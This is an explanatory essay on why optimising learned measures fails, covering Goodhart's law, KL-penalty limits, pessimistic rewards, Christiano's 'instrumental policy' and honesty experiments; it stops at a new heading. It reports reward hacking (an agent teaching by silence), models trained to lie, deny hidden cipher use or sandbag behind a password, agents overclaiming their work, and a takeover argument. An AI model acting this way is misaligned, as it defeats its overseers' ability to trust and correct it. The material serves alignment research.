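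The two-weight model of huskies behaves this way. With snow measured in yards, gradient descent gave shape and snow a weight of 0.5 each, so a husky on a yard of snow scored 1. If someone then searches for photographs with the highest possible score, they can find an empty field under ten yards of snow, which scores 5, five times as much as any husky in the training data. The field's whole score is due to the weight on snow, which came from the prior.

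### Two thousand worthless plans

Suppose a model rates 2,000 plans, all of which are actually worth 0. Half resemble the training data, and the model's errors on these are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other half are unfamiliar, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 1.0. The errors average zero in both groups, so the model has no general bias towards unfamiliar plans.

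The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The highest-rated familiar plan therefore gets a rating of about 0.32, and the highest-rated unfamiliar one about 3.24. Anyone who chooses by rating picks the unfamiliar plan, expecting a value of about 3.24 and getting 0. If every unfamiliar plan were harmful, with a true value of −2, the highest-rated one would still get about 1.24 and be chosen.

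An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because it measures errors on plans drawn at random, and those errors average zero. Christiano points out that neural networks do well on plentiful IID data, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because the highest-rated candidate is not typical even if all the candidates are IID with the training examples.

An obvious precaution is to subtract a safety margin from each rating, in proportion to the uncertainty about it:

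| Deduction from each rating | Best familiar plan | Best unfamiliar plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 3.24 | Unfamiliar |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.24 | Unfamiliar |
| 4 standard deviations | −0.08 | −0.76 | Familiar |

The choice changes when the margin exceeds 3.24 standard deviations, the amount by which chance alone is expected to raise the top rating among 1,000 plans. With a million unfamiliar plans, that amount grows to about 4.86. Subtracting a margin of four then leaves the top plan at 0.86, and it is chosen again. So a margin that is large enough for one search can be too small for a more thorough one. The precaution also requires knowing the standard deviations, but a single trained network outputs only the rating.

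### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Both examples are cases of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart's remark of 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

- In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise.
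- In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to cases far from those in which people observed the relationship between measure and goal, and there the relationship no longer holds.
- In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the relationship. A teacher who alters the grades raises the measure without teaching anybody anything.
- In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals takes advantage of the measure. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras.

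The 2,000 plans are a case of regressional Goodhart and the snowfield is a case of extremal Goodhart. Both need only a search and an imperfect measure, so they apply whenever people choose actions by a model's predictions. The other two kinds, causal and adversarial Goodhart, can also occur. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a causal example from language models. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are long, a model that rates answers may learn to reward length, and selecting for its ratings then produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because the models were too weak, but warned that stronger models might produce them.

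Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In the first, the learned rule is a simplification that works in the observed range, for example because it leaves out terms that are small there and large elsewhere. In the second, the learned rule is right for the observed range, but a different rule holds outside it. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can withstand. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. It calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt.

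The regressional effect is worse when very large errors are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, as in the example of the plans, the effect is weak. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, large errors are much more common, and among the top-rated options a higher rating goes with a *lower* true value.

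### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the same effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54 on average.

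The proof takes one line. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ an unbiased estimate of it. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the option that is really best. Then

$$\mu_k-V_k\;\le\;\mu_k-V_m\;\le\;\mu_m-V_m.$$

The first step holds because $V_k$ is at least as large as $V_m$, and the second because $\mu_m$ is at least as large as $\mu_k$. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The left-hand side is the chooser's surprise, so its average is zero or negative, and it is negative whenever the chooser has some chance of picking the wrong option.

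Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the chooser finds the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54. (The original article gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction reporting an error in their simulation.) Errors that all the options share also do less damage, because overrating every plan by the same amount does not change the ranking.

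Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy piece of evidence and combine it with a prior. Suppose that someone thinks, before seeing the ratings, that the values of plans are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation $\tau$. If a rating $V$ has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the posterior mean of the plan's value is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,V.$$

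Taking the posterior mean shrinks noisy ratings much more than precise ones. Choosing the plan with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment, because once the ratings are fixed, each plan's expected value is its posterior mean. But this holds only if the prior is right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through the proof, points out that the proof uses one symbol for both the average the chooser computes from a stated prior and the average that actually occurs. Ben-Haim (2019) makes the same objection in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asking of the probability distributions, "where do you get these pdf's?"

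For the 2,000 worthless plans, the answer depends heavily on $\tau$:

| Prior standard deviation of plan values | Best familiar plan | Best unfamiliar plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct here) | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.03 | Familiar |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.62 | Unfamiliar |

Someone who does everything Smith and Winkler recommend will still pick the unfamiliar plan if their prior standard deviation is above about 0.32. According to the blog post, this kind of mistake is likely to be common, because people who know little about the options tend to state a prior that is too wide.

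A trained network's ratings depend partly on an implicit prior. Choosing the input with the highest rating would be harmless if that prior were right, but when it is wrong, the search tends to find inputs that the prior causes the network to overrate.

One way to avoid stating a prior is to get a second rating with independent errors. For the winning unfamiliar plan, the second rating would average 0 instead of 3.24. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen plan's value but doesn't improve the choice. The method fails if the two ratings share the same errors, as ratings from two networks with the same architecture and pretraining might.

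### Staying close to a trusted person

Developers can also restrict the search instead of correcting the ratings. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning then changes it so that its answers earn more reward, where the reward is often another model's rating. To stop it from drifting into strange behaviour, developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

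$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the new model takes action $a$ and $\beta(a)$ is the probability that the original model takes it. If the two always agree, the divergence is 0. If the new model always does something that the original would do one time in 1,000, it is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the new model ever does something to which the original gives no probability at all, it is infinite.

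This would be a strong safeguard if $\beta$ were a trusted person, but in practice $\beta$ is a model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent can be close to the imitator and still be far from the person. Suppose that the person would never press a certain button, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives pressing it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from it, and the person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes presses the button. Training an imitator makes the person's divergence from the imitator small, but it doesn't limit the agent's divergence from the person.

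Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. Its prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each additional bit in the shortest program for that hypothesis. For any such hypothesis $\nu$ and any event $E$ that has never happened, there is another hypothesis, $\nu'$, on which the person behaves exactly as $\nu$ predicts until $E$ happens and from then on acts to get nearly the maximum reward. The program for $\nu'$ is $\Delta$ bits longer than the program for $\nu$, enough to describe the event, the reward and a target for the search. So $\nu'$ starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $\nu$. Until $E$ happens, the two make identical predictions, so data cannot change their relative weight.

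When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to behaviour that pursues the reward, even if the person would never act that way. Switching to this behaviour adds about $\Delta$ bits, once, to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator. If $\Delta$ were 30, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a billion, but the switch would add only about 21 nats over the agent's whole life. The theorem is that after any simple, unprecedented event, some policy gets nearly the maximum reward and stays within a small KL budget. The bound does not depend on how safe the person is.

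It doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data either. As data accumulate, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so new ones take longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues also prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

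The theorem shows that such policies exist within the budget, but not that training would find one or that getting nearly the maximum reward is dangerous. For the danger, Cohen and colleagues rely on other work, including an argument that an agent could permanently secure its reward only by taking control of whatever threatens it, including people. They concede that the idealised imitator is an unrealistic algorithm, but they take it seriously because it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so more careful systems might be more prone to the problem. Other penalties can be worse than KL. If the limit is instead on total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even when $\beta$ is a perfect copy of the person.

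### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a small version of the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a second model judged the reply to be. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The agent's design capped its total KL divergence from plain Mixtral at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

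With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and empty lines are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, plain Mixtral assigned further silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent could not reach complete silence, but it used nearly all of its budget moving towards it. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and judged plain Mixtral a better teacher than the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and than the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

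A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues did not examine Mixtral's training data, but they guess that fewer than one in 22,000 of its conversations have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. They also lengthened the conversations without raising the total divergence allowed, which reduced the divergence per token. Silence became no rarer in the 10-nat runs and more common in the 20-nat runs, so a small divergence per token gives little assurance of good behaviour in a long conversation.

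The experiment supports half of the argument, that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show while incurring little penalty. But silence is simple in itself, whereas the theorem requires behaviour that is simple *because* it maximises the reward. There were also few runs, and a silent teacher is harmless. The result still fits the findings of Gao and colleagues, who optimised a simpler stand-in for a designed "real" reward. According to Cohen and colleagues, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly in a parabola, as the stand-in was optimised further. A reader on LessWrong suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would have to look normal too.

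Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models use a KL penalty. More recent work, including work on GLM-4.5 and Olmo, sometimes leaves it out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### Pessimism and what it costs

Cohen and colleagues propose to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible hypothesis assigns it. If the right hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays within a KL budget of this imitator also stays within that budget of the person being imitated. When the hypotheses give different probabilities, the lowest ones add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. The method therefore needs someone available to answer, and an agent held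 this close to human behaviour may never perform as well as it could. The exact method is also intractable, and Cohen and colleagues trust no known approximation where catastrophes are possible.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) puts the pessimism into the prior over rewards. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the Bayesian agent thinks it could also receive a large negative reward, $-L$. Suppose that $L$ is 1,000 and that familiar behaviour reliably earns 0.9. A new scheme that would otherwise earn 1 is then not worth trying if the agent sees more than about a one-in-10,000 chance that it leads to $-L$. When the predicted value falls below a threshold, a safe mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average performance catches up with that of its best mentor, and that the agent's own policy never causes an event of a certain simple kind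 before a mentor has done so. As in the other proposal, people have to supply the safe behaviour.

Most practical work applies pessimism to the reward model, the model whose ratings serve as the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, argue that such a model should output a probability distribution over the reward $r$ instead of a single number. They derive a pessimistic reward,

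$$\tilde r=-\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where $\beta$ is now a positive number that sets the degree of caution. As $\beta$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the worst case. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula gives exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Applied to the 2,000 plans, it still picks the unfamiliar plan at $\beta=0.5$ (2.24 against 0.31) and picks the familiar one at $\beta=0.1$ (−1.76 against 0.27). The formula puts several earlier rules for combining reward models into one family, but somebody still has to choose $\beta$ and find the distribution.

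The distribution usually comes from an ensemble, a group of reward models whose disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty. According to the survey of earlier work in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), ensembles reduce the problem, but errors that the members share can persist. Suppose the error on each unfamiliar plan has a part with standard deviation 0.9 that is the same for every member and an individual part with standard deviation 0.44, for a total of about 1.0. Averaging many members removes the individual part, so the best unfamiliar plan gets a rating of about 2.9. The members disagree by only 0.44, and subtracting four times that leaves about 1.2. The margin that was large enough before is now too small, because disagreement doesn't measure shared error. Ensembles also take more compute, since developers have to train and run several models.

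Other recent methods use only one reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic, then uses its ratings to train language models with and without a KL penalty. The penalty made training work much better with an ordinary reward model, but worse with the pessimistic one. The language model trained on pessimistic ratings without the penalty performed well despite diverging far from its starting point. So a large divergence is not harmful in itself, and a KL penalty can rule out good behaviour as well as bad.

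*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests pessimism in best-of-$N$ selection, where a language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on familiar answers. Its prediction errors, which are larger on unfamiliar answers, serve as the penalty. For most values of $N$, a penalty weight of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 worked better than using only the reward or only the penalty. The experiments used a language model with only three billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how thorough a search the method can withstand. A version that did not use the reward model's features brought little or no benefit. Which answers count as unfamiliar therefore depends on features that a network has learned, and the implicit prior influences those features too.

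*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises an answer more the further it is from the average earlier answer, and the penalty grows fastest in directions in which the earlier answers hardly varied. In the husky data, shape and snow always vary together, so any input that has one without the other would get a very large penalty. This rules out the empty snowfield, but it also rules out a husky on grass. Similarly, among the 2,000 plans, an unfamiliar plan that was really worth 2 would typically be rated −2 after a deduction of four standard deviations. Somebody has to label some of the unfamiliar options to find out which are good.

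## Why a model may learn to say what looks right

A few correct labels on unfamiliar cases would show where a model's prior has gone wrong, but for many important questions nobody can supply them. The model may contain the answers, because it needed the information to make other predictions, so people could try to train it to report them. In 2020 Christiano argued that this training may instead produce a model that gives whatever answers its trainers would accept. That model and one that reports the answers it contains could fit the training data equally well, and the implicit prior would then determine which one people got.

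### What Alice says and what she thinks

Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. People can check its predictions by listening to her, so they can train it to predict well, and it may form a detailed representation of her thoughts as it learns. But they can't check a claim about what she is thinking, and the training doesn't reward the model for describing her thoughts. Christiano calls what Alice says accessible information and what she thinks inaccessible information.

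He defines information as accessible if people can check it, perhaps with the help of other accessible information, or if a model trained on accessible information happens to give it correctly too. He calls the second case transfer. For example, a model that predicts the next day by simulating the physics might also predict the next month. All other information is inaccessible. In this discussion, a model "knows" something if it uses the information to make its predictions.

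Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, repeats Christiano's list of examples in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020). People can check what their computer screen shows, but not so easily whether someone has hacked the computer. They can check whether an argument is convincing, but not whether it is correct. Christiano was unsure how to classify predictions about the coming year, because he did not know whether transfer works over such long periods. One reader objected that even correct transfer is of little use to people who cannot tell it from incorrect transfer.

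Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a model that successfully predicts the positions of the planets, then want it to explain why the planets move as they do. They can score an explanation for brevity and plausibility but can't compare it with the true laws, so they are really training the model to write brief, plausible explanations. A commenter on Flint's post doubted that the model would contain Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers predicted movements in the sky without them. Good predictions therefore don't prove that a model knows the particular thing people want it to explain.

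### Two policies that pass the same checks

A policy is a rule for producing answers. Christiano's intended policy is to report what the model knows, and his instrumental policy is to report whatever will get the best score. His argument has four steps:

1. People can train a model only on scores that they are able to give.
2. Whenever the people giving the scores can recognise the truth, the two policies give the same answers.
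3. The policies come apart where people can't recognise the truth, and those are the questions on which people wanted help.
4. The instrumental policy may be the simpler function, so a learner with a bias towards simple functions may arrive at it.

The first three steps repeat the husky problem, with truth in place of shape and acceptability in place of snow.

The fourth step is less obvious. A model that can already predict people needs only a short addition to follow the instrumental policy, which replaces each question with "What answer would my trainers like best?" To follow the intended policy, it needs machinery that translates its internal representation of Alice's thoughts into English. Suppose that this translator takes $T$ bits to describe and the substitution takes $S$ bits, and that each extra bit halves a policy's prior probability. As long as both policies fit the data, the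 odds remain

$$\frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{instrumental})}=2^{\,S-T}.$$

If $T$ is 500 and $S$ is 100, the intended policy is extremely improbable, but if the values are swapped, it is almost certain. Nobody has measured either length for a real model, so the argument is only that the instrumental policy *could* be simpler.

Errors by the checkers make matters worse. Suppose that the intended policy starts with an advantage of 500 bits, but people mislabel 1% of yes-or-no questions, always in ways that a good model of them would predict. The intended policy reports honestly, so it can do no better than allow a 1% chance that each label is wrong, which loses it about 0.081 bits per question on average. The instrumental policy predicts the mistakes and loses nothing, so the advantage is gone after about 6,200 questions. If the mistakes were random, both policies would lose the same amount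 and the odds between them would not change.

People scoring a model's answers are likely to make predictable mistakes where the truth looks wrong. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of Bob, who refuses ice cream every third day. A model correctly predicts that he will refuse it today. The explanation "It's a cold day, and Bob refuses ice cream on cold days" is false but more convincing than the true one, so a person scoring the two might well prefer it.

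Christiano considers the obvious repair, which is to demand plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts as well as correct predictions of her words. This rules out a model that only predicts her words, because such a model doesn't produce stories about her mind. But it doesn't rule out the instrumental policy, because a sufficiently capable model can work out which stories will pass. A weak model would do this badly, so the problem should grow with the model's understanding of the people who train it. (Predictors that deceive people for aims of their own are a separate worry. The instrumental policy needs no aim beyond a good score.)

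### Would honest people lose the competition?

Christiano's claim about competition is meant to show why an AI that reports only what looks right could be dangerous, rather than just disappointing. Many goals are easier to reach with money, allies and secure computers. In principle, people could have their own AI systems acquire these things, using the same plans as any other system, and then use them for what they care about. But people would have to recognise which plans leave them well off, and that information may be inaccessible. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't have this problem, because paperclips are easy to count.

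Christiano compares people in this position to a company that makes every decision by testing which option does best on some easily measured number. It would use up whatever it doesn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill. Suppose one plan raises this year's profit by 10 but destroys goodwill worth 15, and another raises profit by 6 and leaves goodwill alone. If the company measures only profit, it picks the first plan and ends up 5 worse off, when the second would have left it 6 better off.

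This doesn't yet give the paperclip maker any advantage. If its developers trained it on this year's paperclips, it would squander goodwill too. It learns to protect goodwill only if training covers a long enough period for lost goodwill to reduce the number of paperclips. But a system trained on money over the same period would also learn to protect goodwill, without anybody having to ask it about goodwill. Both systems can use inaccessible information as a means to their goals.

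The number of paperclips measures everything the paperclip maker wants, but money measures only part of what people want. Christiano argues that even if people collected resources now and decided later what to do with them, they would still need to know whether they were in an *actually* good position next year, which depends on things like whether someone is manipulating them. This seems right, since a person's bank balance could keep growing even if an AI system had thoroughly deceived them.

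Agents with easily measured aims can lose something too, though. During training, nobody can count the paperclips that will exist in fifty years, so a long-term paperclip goal also depends on transfer. Christiano answers that people need one particular quantity to be accessible, while the danger arises if any long-term goal that rewards gathering influence is accessible. If there were 100 such goals and transfer had an independent 3% chance of working for each, the probability that it works for at least one would be about 95%. But if all 100 depended on the same fact about how training generalises over long periods, the probability would still be 3%.

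So the claim holds only if people's aims are hard to measure over any period that training can cover, inaccessible information is very valuable in competition, and somebody builds a system whose long-term goal does transfer. Christiano treats whether anyone would build such a system, and how much damage it would do, as separate questions.

### Searching for a policy or designing one

Flint thinks Christiano has found a general flaw in how people build AI. In machine learning, people define a large space of possible policies, set up a test and search for a policy that scores well. Flint points out how odd it would be to run a chopstick factory this way, with one department making sticks of all shapes and another sending back only a score for each. He argues that people have to look inside a model and understand how it works to find out whether it is honest. People design airplanes and ballpoint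 pens, so it is possible to build complicated things without search.

Christiano replied in the comments that search is currently far ahead of design in AI, and that there is no history of competitive designs to learn from. He has some hope that AI systems will become good designers, but he prefers to prepare for the case where people keep using search.

Another commenter raised a difficulty that looks more serious, which is that even if people design a learning algorithm by hand and understand every part of it, what it learns from reading a book is the result of a search. Flint agreed that a well-designed system would still search for explanations and plans once it was running. Designing the system by hand might still help if the design included a part that reliably reports what the system has learned, but somebody would have to know how to build it.

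### Values cannot be read off behaviour

People could also skip the questions and infer what someone wants from their behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a preference for simple explanations is not enough for this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that an observer sees only the behaviour $\pi=p(R)$ but knows it perfectly.

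Consider a man who smokes every evening. All of these descriptions fit his behaviour equally well:

| What he wants | How he chooses | What an assistant serving his wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| To be healthy | Sensibly, except when cravings win | Help him quit |
| Exactly what he does at each moment | Perfectly | Buy him cigarettes |
| Nothing | He acts the same whatever he wants | Anything |
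| To be unhealthy | As in the first row, but with good and bad exchanged | Harm his health |

If the man says he wants to quit, that statement is also behaviour, and each description can account for it. Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

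Preferring the description with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, the usual response, does not rule out the wrong descriptions, because they have short programs too. Given any pair $(p,R)$ that fits, one can run the planner to get the behaviour, then define a new reward function that gives 1 to each action the person takes and 0 to every other. This reward function, together with a planner that always takes the best-rewarded action, is the second row of the table. The extra instructions add at most $c$ bits, where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language, so applying them to the simplest pair that fits gives a pair within $c$ bits of the minimum. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so the true pair and its exact opposite differ in complexity by at most $c$ bits.

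How much damage this does depends on $c$. If $c$ were 10, a prior that halves with each bit could give odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the true pair over its opposite, or the same odds against it. Observation could not change these odds, because both pairs produce the same behaviour.

The second and third rows could be a bigger problem. If the true pair is 1,000 bits longer than the simplest one, a simplicity prior gives it almost no probability. Mindermann and Armstrong think that any sensible account of a person is much longer than the minimum, since it has to specify details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. They offer this only as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments.

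Their results also depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair has the code "0", but choosing that language would amount to stating a prior about human values. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" beyond simplicity, and they hope that a few of these plus a lot of data would be enough. This supports the general idea of an explicit prior, because some assumptions have to be added explicitly if neither simplicity nor observation can supply them.

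### The case for optimism

In a later post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes the simplest thing people could try. They train a model to do a task, such as making money, and also train it to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. If the model buys a stock because it predicts a merger, they want its answers to mention the merger.

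This might work because "answer honestly to the best of your ability" is a natural policy to learn. There may be a simple way to translate the model's representation of the world into language, and the same translator would work for every topic. After seven years of conversations, Christiano has the impression that a large fraction of machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect something like this. He also reports that many alignment researchers are very sceptical of the whole project. He differs from them mainly in method, since he wants to find the simplest case in which honesty is hard to get before concluding that the problem is hard.

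He says the strategy might fail because the training data contains errors and because a model of people is easy to reuse. Careful training can reduce the errors. One of his suggestions, listed in *Introduction to inaccessible information*, is to score a comparison between two answers only when people are confident that one is better. In the example with the 500-bit advantage, this would remove many of the predictable mistakes that eroded the advantage.

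The second depends on what the model has already learned. A system that had never needed to predict people would have to build a model of them from scratch, which would make the instrumental policy harder to learn than the translator. Language models, however, already learn to predict people from pretraining on human text. The same text contains many honest explanations, so pretraining may also teach them part of the translator. Which policy is easier to reach from a pretrained model is therefore an empirical question.

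### Testing whether skill carries over to harder questions

*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) proposes an experiment on a language model that has read both English and French but few translations. Trainers teach the model to answer questions in English about the grammar and word meanings of French sentences, then ask it about their tone. The model already uses tone to predict the next French word, so it has the relevant knowledge. The trainers pretend that nobody can check its answers about tone, but bilingual people can mark them.

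Christiano guessed that the plain version would fail, and that it would be much more likely to work if people also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone, but he put the chance of a strong positive result at no more than about 50%. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* objected that training for plausibility would make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, and so might hide the problem. Christiano's main concern was that the test would be too easy, because pretraining text often contains honest explanations of French but not convincing nonsense about it. He suggested games such as StarCraft as a harder test. He did not expect models like GPT-3 to follow the instrumental policy yet, but thought they might fail to generalise for more ordinary reasons.

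*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Some of the methods tested use easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. Here the easy questions were about which of two numbers is larger. The training fits a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to score each statement for truth. Other methods are unsupervised, meaning that they use no correct answers. They search for a consistent way to label statements, so that a claim and its denial get opposite labels.

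In the test closest to Christiano's worry, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. When Canavan and colleagues added to the prompt a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation on one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a character's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation, so the methods are more likely to find that agreement instead of truth.

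A second dataset contained public statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt specified factual correctness, all but one type of method produced labels that matched political leaning better. The exception was ensembles that combined many unsupervised probes.

Easy-to-hard training gave more encouraging results on malicious computer commands. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence of commands scores above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the unlabelled examples were safe, as they probably would be in practice, no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. The probe trained only on comparing numbers reached 0.87 on the model with 70 billion parameters and 0.67 on the one with 8 billion. This fits the optimists' view that more capable models generalise better, although the evidence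 comes from one task and two models.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. Several methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were nearly as confident about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues say this mixture is not very realistic. They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong generalisation, a line of work from 2023 in which a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor. They conclude that no technique performs reliably, and that in real use people might not notice a failure until it was catastrophic, because they would have no correct answers to compare with.

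*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows why people want such methods and where they must fail. On a gender-prediction task at which pretrained models are much better than people, human labels were only 60% accurate on the test set, and prompting a model with them did not bring out its full ability. But when the task was to choose the better of two poems, and "better" secretly meant that the poem mentioned the sun, the unsupervised method performed at chance. The method can find only concepts already salient to the model, so it relies on the model's prior instead of correcting it.

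### Testing whether honesty carries over

The experiments with probes test whether people can find the truth inside a model, while other experiments try to make the model say it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to admit factual errors when asked whether their last answer was true, in the hope that they will also report hidden objectives. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, measured how far general honesty training carries over to situations it did not cover. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false.

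Wang and colleagues used five test settings with Anthropic's Claude models. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the user's purpose was neutral but wrongly when the user seemed to intend harm. In another, they had trained the model to follow instructions written in a cipher and to deny doing so. Someone who can't read the cipher can't check the denial, even though the model demonstrably uses the cipher. They allowed no training that relied on understanding the test settings.

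The best method was to fine-tune the model to respond honestly to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. For detecting lies, asking the model whether its own statement was true gave an AUROC of 0.82, and asking the honesty-trained version gave 0.88. Truth probes on the model's activations worked less well than both.

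This is real transfer, but people can't rely on the uncheckable answers of a model that is honest 65% of the time. The design also differs from Christiano's case. In three of the settings, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to lie or hide something and then tried to undo it, which doesn't test whether a model with only truthful training drifts towards answers that look right. In one of those settings, the model did maths badly unless the prompt contained a password, and it is unclear whether its wrong answers were lies. When Wang and colleagues had it continue the conversation as the user, it labelled 77% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones.

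*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to AI agents from scientific work, provides evidence that greater capability does not by itself make a model honest. Depending on the model, between 6.4% and 68.2% of assessments of the agents' work found overclaiming. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 overclaimed in 9.7% of assessments and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%, though their overall scores were almost the same. The spread suggests that something other than capability, perhaps how developers trained each model, accounts for much of the difference. An overclaim is not necessarily a lie, however, since the model may not have checked its work.

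### When the reward pays for a bluff

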